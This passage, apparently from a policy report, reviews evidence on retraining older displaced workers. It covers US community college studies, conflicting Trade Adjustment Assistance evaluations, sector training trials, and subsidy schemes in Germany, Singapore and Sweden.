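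In the year before the layoff, older men who later took more courses earned more than their own trend predicted, by about $9 a quarter for each technical credit and $13 for each other credit. Between the layoff and enrollment, they earned less than predicted, by about $12 or $13 a quarter for each credit of either kind. The courses could not have caused these differences, because the men had not yet taken them. Yet the differences are about as large as the estimated gain from a technical credit, $12 a quarter, and larger than the estimated $4 gain from any other credit.

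The workers who studied most had therefore suffered unusually large drops in pay. If those drops were permanent, the model overestimated what these workers would have earned without training and so understated the gains from the courses. If the drops were partly temporary, some of that pay would have come back anyway, and the estimated gains include that recovery. Adding controls for industry and local job markets barely changed the test result or the estimated gains. The test doesn't settle the direction of the bias, but the researchers argue that they are no more likely to have overstated the gains than to have understated them, and that the figures for older workers may be too low.

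### Unemployed workers in Ohio

Leung and Pei dealt with the drop in earnings more directly. They used records of 1.9 million unemployment claims filed in Ohio from 2004 to 2011. In about 72,000 cases, the worker enrolled at a public community college or technical center within two years. They matched each enrollee with a worker of the same sex who had lost a job in the same quarter and had a similar estimated chance of enrolling. They estimated that chance from age, race, industry, tenure, three years of earnings before the layoff, and earnings in every quarter between the layoff and enrollment.

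The last item made a large difference. Without it, enrollees appeared to be earning 4% less than their matches in the third and fourth years after enrolling, but with it they were earning about 6% more. Enrollees and their matches may still differ in other ways. For example, a worker who didn't enroll may have had a job offer in hand, which would make the courses look less useful than they were.

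Ohio's enrollees were a broader group than Washington's. They were 36 on average, and 35% had held the lost job for a year or less. About 26% earned a degree, certificate or license within four years. Ohio workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs are closer to the usual idea of a displaced worker. *The Effect of Job Displacement on College Enrollment* reports that close to 10% of them enrolled in public colleges and 29% of those who enrolled completed a degree, though many might have enrolled without the layoff.

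In the first two years, enrollees in Leung and Pei's sample earned $381 less per quarter than their matches. In the third and fourth years, they earned $348 more per quarter. The table compares groups of enrollees with their matches, and the last column also subtracts any earnings gap that existed before the layoff.

| Enrollees | First two years | Third and fourth years | Third and fourth years, minus earlier gap |
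|---|---|---|---|
| All | −8% | +6% | +6% |
| Under 40 | −8% | +6% | +4% |
| 40 and over | −7% | +6% | +8% |
| Over 6 years in the lost job | −6% | +7% | +3% |
| From manufacturing | −17% | +2% | 0% |

People aged 40 and over did at least as well as younger people, which agrees with the Washington result. This group includes over 25,000 enrollees, but Leung and Pei did not divide it further, so the result is weak evidence about people aged 55 or 60. The results are less encouraging for manufacturing workers, who make up many of the older displaced workers. Enrollees from manufacturing may see gains later, because they were more likely than their matches to change industry and had to start again without their old skills.

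Ohio's enrollees gave up about $3,000 in pay over two years, far less than the $12,350 that Jacobson and his co-authors estimated for one year of credits in Washington. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many people in Ohio probably studied part-time. But the gap fits the suspicion that part of the Washington figure reflects people who enrolled because they couldn't find work, and it suggests that the 1.4% return for older men is too low.

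Enrollees who trained with Workforce Investment Act funding gave up much more in earnings. They earned 33% less than their matches in the first two years and only 4% more in the third and fourth. These enrollees were older than the others, and more than half had worked in manufacturing.

Earnings gains also depended on when people were laid off. Those laid off in 2006 and 2007, who finished their courses during the Great Recession, had gained almost nothing after four years. Those laid off in 2010 and early 2011, who returned to a recovering job market, had gained 8% to 12%. Leung and Pei could follow an early group of about 16,000 enrollees for ten years, by which time the enrollees were earning 13% more than their matches.

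Most of the gain in the first four years came from working more. Enrollees worked an average of 7.9 weeks a quarter, compared with 7.3 for their matches, and earned about the same per week. After four years, neither group was earning as much as before the layoff. This matters for displaced workers with long tenure, since lower pay in the new job accounts for most of their loss. By the tenth year, employed enrollees in the early group were also earning about 6% more than their employed matches.

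People who changed industry account for the entire gain at the end of the fourth year. Women moved mainly into health care, and men into health care and construction. The number of extra workers in health care was close to the number who had taken health courses, and 73% of the people who took those courses and then worked in the industry had earned a credential. Many of these credentials were in practical nursing, nursing assistance or registered nursing, where workers often need a license or certificate to be hired. These findings are consistent with the high returns to Washington's technical group, which included health courses. Leung and Pei note that moving many more people into health care could lower wages there and crowd out other workers, which their estimates don't account for.

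They estimate a social rate of return of 8% and a return to the enrollee of 15%, assuming that the average enrollee works for another 30 years and keeps the tenth-year gain throughout. For comparison, they report that the preferred estimates of the social return in the published Washington study were 4% to 14%.

An older worker can't count on 30 more years of earnings after retraining. Leung and Pei estimate that the average enrollee recovers their own costs 8 years after enrolling and that society recovers its costs after 14. A 55-year-old enrollee who gained as much as the average and retired at 67 would come out ahead, but society would not recover its costs.

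## Trade Adjustment Assistance and its conflicting evaluations

For laid-off men aged 35 and over in Washington State, lost pay was the largest cost of a year of college. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program open only to people who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade, covered part of that cost by paying them a weekly income while they trained, often for two years. Its two main modern evaluations seem to contradict each other. One team estimated a loss to society of $53,802 per participant, while another researcher found that workers with access to TAA earned about $50,000 more over ten years than they would have without it.

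### From petition to paid training

Congress created TAA in 1962 at the urging of President Kennedy, who wanted to lower tariffs without leaving workers harmed by imports to bear the whole cost. Officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history by the US research organization Equitable Growth. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to under 15% in the next two years. Later Congresses expanded TAA, most generously in 2009, but let it lapse in 2022. It now serves only workers who qualified before then.

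At least three workers, or their employer, their union or a state career center, had to petition the Labor Department for Trade Adjustment Assistance within a year of the layoff. An investigator then decided whether imports had cut the firm's sales or the firm had moved production abroad. From 2002, workers at some suppliers and customers of such firms could qualify too. Approval, known as certification, usually covered everyone who lost a job at the plant from a year before the petition to two years after the decision.

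Certified workers could then choose a course. Under the rules Congress passed in 2002, TAA paid for up to two years of occupational training, plus remedial classes for people who needed them. When ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, usually after 26 weeks, workers could draw the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks, and for 52 more if they were in training. Officials waived the training requirement for some workers during the first 26 of these extra weeks, for example if they expected to retire. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could instead claim part of the difference in pay.

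### Participants and other unemployed workers

Everyone who qualified was entitled to TAA, so evaluators couldn't assign places at random. The Labor Department hired Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates to use matching instead. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) sampled workers in 26 states whose petitions succeeded between November 2005 and October 2006. They matched participants with manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment benefits at about the same time but did not qualify for TAA. The two groups were alike in many respects, including age, sex, schooling, health, past earnings and time in the lost job. The researchers interviewed both groups twice, the second time about four years after most of them had lost their jobs.

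Only about half of eligible workers counted as participants, meaning they received training, extended income support or another substantial benefit. More than 90% of participants received the income support, and about half took TAA-funded training.

About 66% of participants took some education or training, versus 27% of the comparison group, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, versus 6 weeks. About 51% earned a credential, versus 21%. Yet in the fourth year after their benefit claims, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked 33 weeks, versus 35. Among people who had taken occupational courses and were working that year, only 37% had jobs in the occupation they had trained for.

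D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, used these results to estimate a loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants lost $26,837 each, because their extra benefits did not make up for lower earnings during the program, which lasted almost 80 weeks on average, and afterward. The rest of society lost $26,965 per participant, just over half of it in program costs. The estimate leaves out any value TAA had in making trade agreements easier to pass, which the researchers thought could outweigh the loss.

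It also leaves out anything participants gained after the fourth year. To break even, they would have had to earn an average of at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. Someone who lost a job at 55 and planned to stop work at 65 would have only six years after the study period to make up the same loss, which would take about $6,000 a year more at the study's 4% discount rate.

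### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the lenient-official design. About 250 Labor Department investigators handled the petitions in the study, and some approved a much larger share than others. The Department assigned cases mainly by workload but gave some to investigators who knew the industry, so Hyman compared petitions only within narrowly defined industries and adjusted for how much each investigator specialized. When the assigned investigator's approval rate was 10 percentage points higher, a petition was about 6 points more likely to be approved.

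Hyman linked petitions from 1990 to 2011 to Census Bureau earnings records for 24 states and the District of Columbia. The main results cover about 177,000 workers aged 22 to 65 who lost their jobs in the year before the decision on their petition. They were 44 on average and had earned less than $50,000 a year. Age, sex, race and schooling barely predicted whether a worker's petition reached a lenient investigator. The estimated effect on earnings before the layoffs was only $334 a year and not statistically significant, as expected if petitions were assigned to investigators close to randomly.

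The table shows how much certification changed workers' average earnings, with the year of the decision as year 0. The last two columns split workers by whether their state was above or below the median for weeks of training per TAA participant.

| Year | All workers | States with longer training | States with shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,100 | −$9,400 | −$5,400 |
| 1 | −$2,700 | −$4,000 | +$500 |
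| 2 | +$6,400 | +$4,300 | +$10,000 |
| 3 | +$9,300 | +$7,600 | +$12,400 |
| 4 | +$8,700 | +$7,000 | +$11,700 |
| 5 | +$7,200 | +$6,800 | +$7,700 |
| 6 | +$8,400 | +$9,600 | +$7,000 |
| 7 | +$7,900 | +$9,600 | +$6,300 |
| 8 | +$4,800 | +$5,900 | +$4,200 |
| 9 | +$5,000 | +$5,800 | +$4,300 |
| 10 | +$1,000 | not reported | not reported |

Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in the first two years and then earned more than they otherwise would have for eight years. The yearly figures add up to a net gain of about $48,000, close to Hyman's own estimate of $50,000. By the tenth year the gain had almost disappeared. Hyman reached the same two conclusions in the 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

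Hyman attributes the fade to skills that employers wanted for only a few years. Certification did not raise workers' formal education, and most trainees took vocational courses. Between 2001 and 2007, trainees most often prepared for jobs such as computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Many people who had lost jobs making men's clothing trained as sewing machine operators. But the gain may also have faded because workers whose petitions failed eventually found steady jobs, since about two-thirds of it came from being in work more of the time.

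Hyman found that in states with longer training, the gains peaked in years six and seven and were still higher in year nine than in year two, while in the other states they fell by about two-thirds from their peak. This is limited support for long courses, because the two groups of states were only about $1,500 apart by year nine, and most of the yearly estimates are too imprecise to tell them apart. Over the first ten years, counting year 0, workers in states with shorter training gained more in total, about $59,000 compared with about $43,000 in states with longer training. States with longer training may also have differed in other ways. D'Amico and Schochet found no link between the length of a course and how well trainees did afterward, although that comparison didn't establish cause either.

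Hyman's estimates are large enough to call for caution. Hyman estimates that certification raised earnings by an average of $10,256 a year in years two to ten, but the standard error is $5,087, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $20,000. That average is also higher than the estimate for any single year. The yearly figures average about $6,500 and include certified workers who never used TAA. If half took part, as in the Mathematica study, and the rest gained nothing, participants gained about $13,000 a year on average. That would be nearly half of what these workers had earned before the layoff, and several times the $1,600 that a year of college credits added for older men in Washington.

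Even so, the estimated return to society was modest. Hyman put it at 9.1% a year if raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, 4% if it costs 50 cents and zero if it costs 75 cents. The return to the workers was 49.5%, since their only cost was lost earnings.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The length of follow-up explains much of the gap between the totals. By Hyman's estimates, certified workers were only about $5,000 ahead by the end of year three, around when Mathematica did its last interviews, and the rest of the gain came later. But the results also differ for the same period. In the fourth year after their claims, Mathematica's participants earned $3,300 less than the comparison group. At roughly the same stage, Hyman's workers were earning $6,000 to $9,000 more than they would have without certification.

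The 2008 recession may account for some of that. Most of the workers in Mathematica's study lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and about half of the trainees finished their courses after the recession had begun. Most of the comparison group, who trained much less, had gone back to work before jobs became scarce. Ohio's results fit this explanation, since workers laid off there in 2006 and 2007 had gained almost nothing from college after four years. D'Amico and Schochet thought only a longer follow-up could confirm it.

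Other evidence suggests that the recession was not the main reason. Two earlier Mathematica evaluations cited by Equitable Growth, one of people who began receiving TAA in 1976 and one of recipients in the late 1980s, also compared recipients with other unemployed workers and found little or no benefit. Hyman's sample includes good and bad years, and the gains were almost twice as large for workers laid off in counties with above-median unemployment. TAA therefore still helped workers laid off in weak local job markets, though this may not hold for those who finish a course during a national recession.

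The choice of comparison group probably matters more. As with college courses, people may be more likely to enroll in TAA if their job search is going badly. Schochet and colleagues tested this by comparing participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits. The $3,300 gap in fourth-year earnings disappeared, and participants worked about three weeks more than the comparison group. The researchers regard this as an upper limit on TAA's effect, because the promise of further payments may have led some participants to use up their benefits instead of taking a job.

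Hyman tested the same problem differently, by first comparing workers whose petitions had succeeded with those whose petitions had failed, without using the investigators' leniency. In this comparison, certified workers seemed to earn $964 a year less after training. When Hyman used leniency for the same workers and years, the estimate became a gain of $10,256. The difference suggests that trade had harmed certified workers more in ways the records did not show. Mathematica's matching used much more detailed information than Hyman's simple comparison, so it may have removed more of this bias, though not necessarily all.

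The two estimates also describe different people. Mathematica measured the effect on the average participant, including those who drew income support without training. Participants who took TAA-funded courses seemed to do better than those who only drew the payments, although Schochet and colleagues caution that the two groups may have differed from the start. Hyman measured the effect on workers whose petition a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject, whether or not they enrolled. These borderline cases may involve workers whom trade harmed less and who could more easily find other work, but Hyman found no significant difference in gains between industries more and less exposed to trade.

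The effects of other differences between the samples remain untested. Hyman's records did not cover Michigan, Ohio or Wisconsin, and most of the plants were stand-alone factories in rural areas. Hyman's sample also excluded everyone who had earned $50,000 or more, including some of the people with the most to lose by studying. Mathematica's sample had no earnings limit, and the workers eligible for TAA tended to have held relatively well-paid jobs for a long time.

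Hyman's design accounts better for hidden differences between workers, so the study is the stronger evidence on whether TAA raised earnings at all. It is much less reliable on how large the gain was.

### Results by age

By the middle of the third year, the younger participants in Mathematica's study had caught up with their comparison group in employment, and by the end of the study their earnings were no longer significantly lower. Older participants had significantly lower employment and earnings than their comparison group throughout the four years. D'Amico and Schochet also found that the costs exceeded the benefits in every age group. The sample ranged in age from 16 to 80, but the summaries of the findings refer only to "younger" and "older" participants, so it is unclear whether the disadvantage began at 45 or at 60.

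It is also unclear whether training failed the older participants. TAA increased training most among the young, so a larger share of the older group's result may reflect income support alone. Some older participants had waivers because they expected to retire, and matching on age and health can't fully identify comparable people who were about to stop working. The finding shows that TAA as a whole left older participants with lower earnings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

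Hyman adjusted for age but did not report separate effects for older workers. The workers studied averaged 44 years old, and most had time to collect the full ten years of gains, which someone near retirement would not. If a 60-year-old gained as much each year as Hyman's average worker and retired at the end of year four, the figures in the table imply a net gain of about $29,000 in a state with shorter training but less than $6,000 in a state with longer training.

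Older workers who are less willing to move or change industry may also gain less each year. In counties with high unemployment, certified workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area for work and 28 points more likely to change industry. The overall gains came mainly from workers who moved or changed industry, though Hyman warns that these workers may differ from those who stayed.

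### How many workers TAA reached, and how quickly

From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training, according to Equitable Growth. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million U.S. jobs in total over the early to mid-2000s. Even if 50,000 workers had entered training in each of seven years, there would have been only 350,000 trainees, about one for every six jobs lost, and some of those trainees had lost their jobs to trade with other countries.

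Before 2009, only workers in firms that produced goods could qualify, and a layoff counted only if someone filed a petition. Workers depended partly on their former employer, since petitions from companies in Hyman's data were about 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than those from state career centers. Even after certification, about half of the eligible workers received no substantial help.

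Certification was slow because officials had to establish why each plant had cut jobs. Investigators requested confidential sales and production data from the company and could subpoena it. In 2002, Congress gave the Labor Department 40 days to decide on a complete petition. State officials told evaluators that decisions came much faster after that, and by the time of the Mathematica study they typically took one to two months.

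The Department's decision on a petition was only one of several steps. Someone first had to suspect that trade had caused the layoff and file the petition, which could happen up to a year afterward. Once the Department certified the plant, state staff had to get a list of workers from the employer, write to them and check that each person was eligible. According to Equitable Growth, people often waited months or years between losing a job and using TAA. In Mathematica's sample, participation peaked in the third quarter after workers claimed unemployment benefits.

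In 2002, Congress tried to get workers into training sooner by ending their extended payments unless they enrolled within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of losing their job, whichever came later. Some local staff thought this rushed people into choosing a course. States protected many workers' payments by granting waivers, which made the deadline largely ineffective and created a lot of paperwork. By the time Congress relaxed the deadline and opened TAA to service workers in 2009, the recession had produced long waiting lists for training.

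## Training built around employers in the United States, Germany and Singapore

Most people who were working after a Trade Adjustment Assistance course were not in the occupation they had trained for. They had chosen a course before looking for an employer. In sector programs, staff first choose an industry in which local employers are hiring, ask those employers which skills and certificates they want, and then recruit people to train for those jobs. American community organizations began running such programs in the late 1980s, mostly for low-income people, and Congress made the approach part of federal training policy in 2014.

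### From screening to follow-up

WorkAdvance, a model that four local organizations tried from 2011, shows the usual steps. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff first screened applicants for people who could finish the training and whom employers in the industry would hire. Successful applicants attended sessions on the industry, how to look for work in it and how to behave on the job. They then took an occupational course leading to a certificate that employers across the industry recognize. The course lasted 15 weeks at Per Scholas, a Bronx nonprofit that trains people for computer support jobs. Courses at the other sites ran from 2 to 32 weeks and covered trades such as welding, truck driving, pest control and medical billing.

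Staff who knew the local employers then helped trainees find a job. They stayed in touch with the worker and the employer afterward to sort out problems, suggest next steps, and quickly find another job for anyone who lost the first. The program cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant, depending on the site.

Project QUEST in San Antonio uses much longer courses. Participants enroll full-time at a community college, mostly to become nurses or other health workers, and receive weekly counselling, help with tuition and, if they need it, remedial teaching. They stay for 23 months on average. New Orleans ran courses of intermediate length in its Career Pathways program from 2016 to 2018. Trainees spent 20 hours a week in class for two months and could usually continue for two more. The city met employers every quarter to plan the courses, which prepared people for manufacturing, health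 care or computing jobs.

### Results of the American trials

Evaluators tested each of these programs with a lottery among people who had passed the screening. The gains below are averages for everyone offered a place, and people who lost the lottery could train elsewhere.

| Program | People in the trial | Age | Effect on yearly or quarterly earnings | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, earlier trial | 443 | 33 on average | +32% in year 2 | 2 years |
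| WorkAdvance, four sites including Per Scholas | 2,564 | 34 on average | +13% in years 2 and 3 | 10 years |
| Project QUEST | 410 | 18 to 64 | +15% to 20% in years 9 to 14 | 14 years |
| New Orleans Career Pathways | 389 | about 40 on average | +12% after training | just over a year on average |

The WorkAdvance average hides large differences between the sites. The next table combines estimates from *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) with the seventh-year results from *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022).

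| Site | Industry | Average age | Extra earnings per year, years 2 and 3 | Average earnings, year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, Bronx | Computing | 31 | $4,877 | +14% |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 35 | $1,532 | no significant effect |
| Madison Strategies Group, Tulsa | Transportation, manufacturing | 35 | $870 | no significant effect |
| St. Nicks Alliance, Brooklyn | Environmental cleanup, pest control | 35 | −$90 | no significant effect |

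Only the gain at Per Scholas was statistically significant in years 2 and 3. In year 7, Towards Employment and St. Nicks Alliance also raised the share of people earning $40,000 or more, so they may have raised some participants' earnings without changing the average much. Per Scholas had been running its program since 1998. Madison Strategies was new to Tulsa and Towards Employment was new to manufacturing, and both did somewhat better with people who enrolled later.

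According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, people offered a place in the program earned about $42,000 (16%) more than the control group over ten years, and the program cost about $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, paid for the long-term follow-ups. The yearly gain was above $5,000 in years 7 and 8 but fell to $2,486 in year 9 and $1,971 in year 10, neither of which was statistically significant. Later estimates are less precise because people's earnings spread out as their careers diverge, so it's unclear how much of the decline is real. The gain from Trade Adjustment Assistance in Hyman's study had also almost disappeared by the tenth year. A worker who retrains at 55 and retires at 65 would lose little if the gain shrank that late.

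Project QUEST's gains took longer to appear. Participants earned slightly less than the control group in the first two years, while most were studying, and the gain became statistically significant only in the fourth. Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* reports that participants were still earning about $6,000 a year more in years 9 to 14, in 2022 dollars, although the estimates for the last two of those years were not statistically significant, as one might expect with only 410 people. The same page gives the cost as $14,400 per participant, while the San Antonio Report, a local news site, gives $16,244. Either cost is small compared with more than a decade of higher pay. But someone who enrolled at 60 and stopped work at 65 would get only about two years of clearly higher earnings in return for nearly two years of study.

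In New Orleans, people offered training earned $436 more per quarter afterward than the control group, a difference barely significant at the 10% level. *Outcome Mechanisms for Improved Employment and Earnings through Screened Job Training* (Baird, Engberg and Gutierrez, 2021) estimates that people who completed the first course gained $1,054 a quarter, or about 30%. Nearly all of the gain went to people who had no job when they applied. The offer raised their earnings by $1,450 a quarter, compared with average earnings of $2,604 for similar people in the control group, and made them 10 percentage points more likely to be working. For people who already had a job, the estimate was a loss of about $570 a quarter, which was not statistically significant.

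The New Orleans results also differed by industry. Health care trainees gained $1,756 a quarter and were far more likely to work in a hospital. Manufacturing trainees gained $369, and computing trainees seem to have gained nothing. The health care groups had only about 100 people and the computing groups about 110, so a second trial might well rank the industries differently. Still, Per Scholas had much more success training people for computing, so one program's gains in an industry may not carry over to another program.

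Three newer trials of health care programs, one in several states, one in San Diego and one in Seattle, found no detectable gain in earnings after three years. Katz and colleagues note that these programs added little to the training people received, because the control groups found courses on their own, and that they seem to have prepared people for lower-paid jobs than QUEST did. In another trial, vouchers under the Workforce Investment Act also added little training, for the same reason. At Per Scholas, by contrast, 54% of the people offered a place earned a relevant certificate, compared with 8% of the control group. An Illinois manufacturing program that raised the share with a certificate by 55 percentage points also raised second-year earnings by 28%.

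### Why the better programs raise pay

Unlike most job-search assistance, the successful sector programs moved people into better-paid work. WorkAdvance increased the number of quarters in which people worked by only 5% in years 2 and 3, too little to explain a 13% rise in earnings. It mainly changed where people worked. The share whose latest job was in the industry they had applied to train for rose from 21% to 45%.

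The industry a program chooses therefore matters a great deal. The two most common computing jobs among Per Scholas participants paid an average of about $49,000 and $63,000 a year nationally. Pest control workers, the most common group at St. Nicks, averaged about $27,000, and personal care aides, the most common health care job at Towards Employment, averaged about $13,000. A welder who used to earn $45,000 would not recover that income as a personal care aide, however good the training.

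However, moving people into better-paid industries can't explain all of WorkAdvance's effect on pay. If it did, each person moved would have had to gain about $10,500 a year. In the control group, people who worked in those industries earned only about $5,000 more than those who did not, and some of that gap probably reflects their stronger qualifications. Katz and colleagues conclude that trainees also got better jobs within the industry, or could command more pay outside it, though errors in how people reported their industry could explain part of the difference between the two figures.

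Katz and colleagues think employers had not trained these people themselves most likely because of poaching. A firm that pays to teach a welder a skill every factory wants may lose the welder to a competitor, so it trains fewer people than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Workers on low incomes often can't pay for the course either. An outside program can fill that gap, and because the gap is permanent, its graduates' gains should last. If the programs were merely quick to spot temporary shortages, the gains should shrink as other people trained for the same jobs. Gains lasting 6 years in WorkAdvance and 11 years in QUEST favored the poaching explanation when the paper appeared in 2021. The smaller gains at Per Scholas in years 9 and 10, published later, weaken that evidence a little.

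Another possibility is that the gains come mostly from the coaching and introductions to employers, and very little from the course. The evidence on this comes from Madison Strategies and Towards Employment, which at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs without training them. Staff thought the results were poor and switched to training nearly everyone first. The estimated gains were larger for people who enrolled after the switch, but the differences could easily be due to chance, and the staff had also gained experience by then. Katz and colleagues regard this as a hint that training matters and that the other services make it more effective.

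### Few participants were older displaced workers

None of these programs selected people for having lost a long-held job. WorkAdvance applicants needed a family income below twice the federal poverty line, and those with jobs had to be earning less than $15 an hour. More than a third had been out of work for at least seven months. Displaced workers were probably a minority, since only 16% were receiving unemployment benefits, which most people who had just lost a steady job could have claimed. Their number is uncertain because some of the long-term unemployed may have used up their benefits.

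The average ages suggest that few participants were close to retirement. A group of 2,564 people averaging 34 probably includes several hundred over 40, but they are spread over four sites with very different results. Hendra and colleagues report that the effects did not differ dramatically between the groups compared, and that WorkAdvance raised earnings among the long-term unemployed. That is encouraging for displaced workers who have been searching for months, but it doesn't show what happened to workers in their fifties.

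The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research organization, notes that Project QUEST participants aged 25 to 64 were more likely than those aged 18 to 24 to be earning $24,000 a year or more, and presents this as a sign that the older group benefited more. But people over 25 usually earn more than 20-year-olds with or without training, so the comparison would need the same age groups from the control group. The 25-to-64 group also combines 28-year-olds with 60-year-olds, so the comparison doesn't isolate older workers.

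Participants in the New Orleans trial came closest in age to older displaced workers, averaging about 40, with more than half over 35. The city drew its lottery separately for people above and below 35, but Baird and colleagues break down the main earnings results by industry and by whether people had a job, not by age. Because people without jobs gained so much, they suggest that federal programs for displaced workers might do better if they screened applicants and involved employers as the New Orleans program did. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because some of these people had quit their last job or never had one. Participants' recorded earnings before training averaged about $14,000 a year, far less than most long-tenured workers lose.

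Previous pay affects what a 13% or 30% gain means. The first Per Scholas trial enrolled people who had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before, so they gave up little by studying, and a first job in computer support was a large step up. For a 52-year-old who had earned $60,000 at a closed factory, the same job might mean a large pay cut. The course would still be worth taking if that job paid more than anything else on offer, but the gain could be much smaller than in the trials. In New Orleans, people who already had work saw no detectable gain, which fits the idea that these courses help most when people's other options are poor.

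### What screening leaves out

Staff in New Orleans asked applicants to attend an orientation, take a drug test, pass a reading and arithmetic test and complete a scored 45-minute interview. WorkAdvance sites required reading and arithmetic at a sixth- to tenth-grade level and, in many cases, the ability to train full-time. Anyone who missed a compulsory session was also ruled out, which served as a test of motivation. Per Scholas also rejected people qualified enough to find a job easily without its help.

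The trial comparisons are fair because everyone in the lottery had passed the screening, but the results apply only to people who would pass it. The trials do not show whether the applicants whom staff turned away would have gained less, the same or more. Those applicants might have dropped out, failed to earn the certificate, or earned it and still not been hired. A sector program's value also depends partly on its record with employers, who may interview a candidate because recent graduates turned out well. Admitting many people who struggle could damage that record and lower the gains for everyone else.

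The 28 areas in the Workforce Investment Act trial often gave jobseekers a similar test, but they used it to decide what support people needed, not to choose trainees. That trial detected no gain from training money, though the lack of screening may not be the reason, since its courses also had weaker links to employers. Katz and colleagues treat looser screening as an open question. They mention a proposal to prepare people who fail the first time, for example through subsidized temporary jobs, and then let them apply again.

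Older displaced workers would find some of these requirements easy to meet. Someone who has kept a job for 20 years can usually turn up on time and probably has references. A written arithmetic test may be harder for a 56-year-old who left school at 17, and in Washington State many older trainees seem not to have been prepared for technical courses. Eligibility rules could also exclude some displaced workers. A laid-off worker whose spouse earns a good salary would have been over WorkAdvance's income limit, and one with a strong résumé might have been too well qualified for Per Scholas. A program for displaced workers could drop both rules, but it would then admit people with better alternatives, for whom there is less evidence of a gain.

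### Paying firms to train people they employ

Trainees in a sector program take a course and then look for a job, while Germany and Singapore have subsidized training for people who already have one. Germany has paid toward courses for employees aged 45 and over in small firms, who keep their jobs while they learn. Under Singapore's career conversion programmes, a company hires someone from a different occupation and trains them for the new one. The government pays part of the salary during the training, and a larger share for workers aged 40 and over.

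In Germany, a 50-year-old employee may learn to use new machinery before the old skill loses its value. This could prevent a layoff but doesn't help someone whose plant has already closed. Singapore's approach can reach people after a job loss, and it removes most of the forgone earnings because trainees draw a salary from the start. The hard part is finding a firm willing to hire a 50-year-old beginner, and the wage subsidy is meant to reduce the firm's risk.

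A common objection to such subsidies is that firms collect public money for training they would have done anyway. Suppose a government pays $3,000 toward each of 100 courses, and firms would have paid for 60 of them without help. The $300,000 has then bought only 40 additional courses, at $7,500 each, even if the other 60 were excellent.

Subsidies may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway. Evaluators can easily miss this when they compare employees who took subsidized courses with similar employees who did not, because that comparison measures the effect of training rather than the effect of the subsidy. It may also overstate the benefit of training, since managers tend to pick people they already plan to keep. An age cutoff gives a better test of the subsidy. If eligibility starts at 45 and the subsidy increases training, employees aged 46 should train noticeably more often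 than employees aged 44. Even a clear jump could be misleading if firms delayed courses until employees turned 45.

Firms have good reason to pay for skills that only they can use, such as their own procedures, so public money spent on those probably replaces private money. They have less reason to pay for a recognized certificate, which could help a competitor poach the employee, so a subsidy for certified courses is more likely to add training. Requiring subsidized courses to lead to such a certificate would therefore reduce waste and better protect workers if the firm later closed. Katz and colleagues cite a trial in Uganda in which certified vocational training produced more lasting gains than in-firm training of the same length, although the participants were disadvantaged young people, not mid-career workers.

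A 58-year-old is less likely than a 28-year-old to be poached, so fear of losing the trained worker may not be why an employer decides against training. The firm may instead expect too few years of work in return, and training that isn't worth the cost to the firm may not be worth it to society either. The case for a subsidy then depends on whether the training keeps people working longer than they otherwise would have, since each extra year brings the government more tax revenue and reduces what it pays in benefits. The American trials can't show whether it does so in Germany or Singapore, because most of their participants were unemployed and decades from retirement.

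## Long courses at public expense in Sweden and Denmark

Subsidies to firms help only people an employer wants to keep or hire. Sweden and Denmark also pay adults to leave work for months or years and study. Sweden has done so on a scale that few countries have matched, so it is the best place to see how results change as more people enroll.

### Mass training in the slump of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, Sweden's labor market suffered its worst shock since the 1930s, according to *Did Active Labour Market Policies Help Sweden Rebound from the Depression* (Forslund and Krueger, 2008). Unemployment rose from about 2% to over 8% in three years. The government responded by putting people into training courses and subsidized jobs, which at their peak held about 5% of the labor force. Training courses typically lasted around six months. Trainees received a grant equal to unemployment benefit,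 which was then about 80% of previous pay up to a ceiling, and taking part renewed their right to that benefit.

Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström (2001), in *Does active labour market policy work?*, surveyed the studies of these programs. They found hardly any evidence that the programs improved the matching of jobseekers to vacancies, but some signs that they kept people in the labor force. Subsidized jobs crowded out ordinary ones, while training apparently did not. People who trained in the 1990s were no more likely to find work afterward than similar people who hadn't, although studies of courses from the early 1980s, when unemployment was much lower, had found gains.

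The survey doesn't establish why the results got worse. Training is unlikely to lead to a job when there are few vacancies, and officials who have to fill many places can't be selective about courses or applicants. Some people probably enrolled mainly to renew their benefits, a use of training that Calmfors and colleagues wanted to end. They concluded that the programs had probably lowered both regular employment and open unemployment, which doesn't count people in a program. They also concluded that programs of this size were not an efficient policy. These findings cover workers of all ages, so they are better evidence about the effects of scale than about older trainees.

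### The Adult Education Initiative

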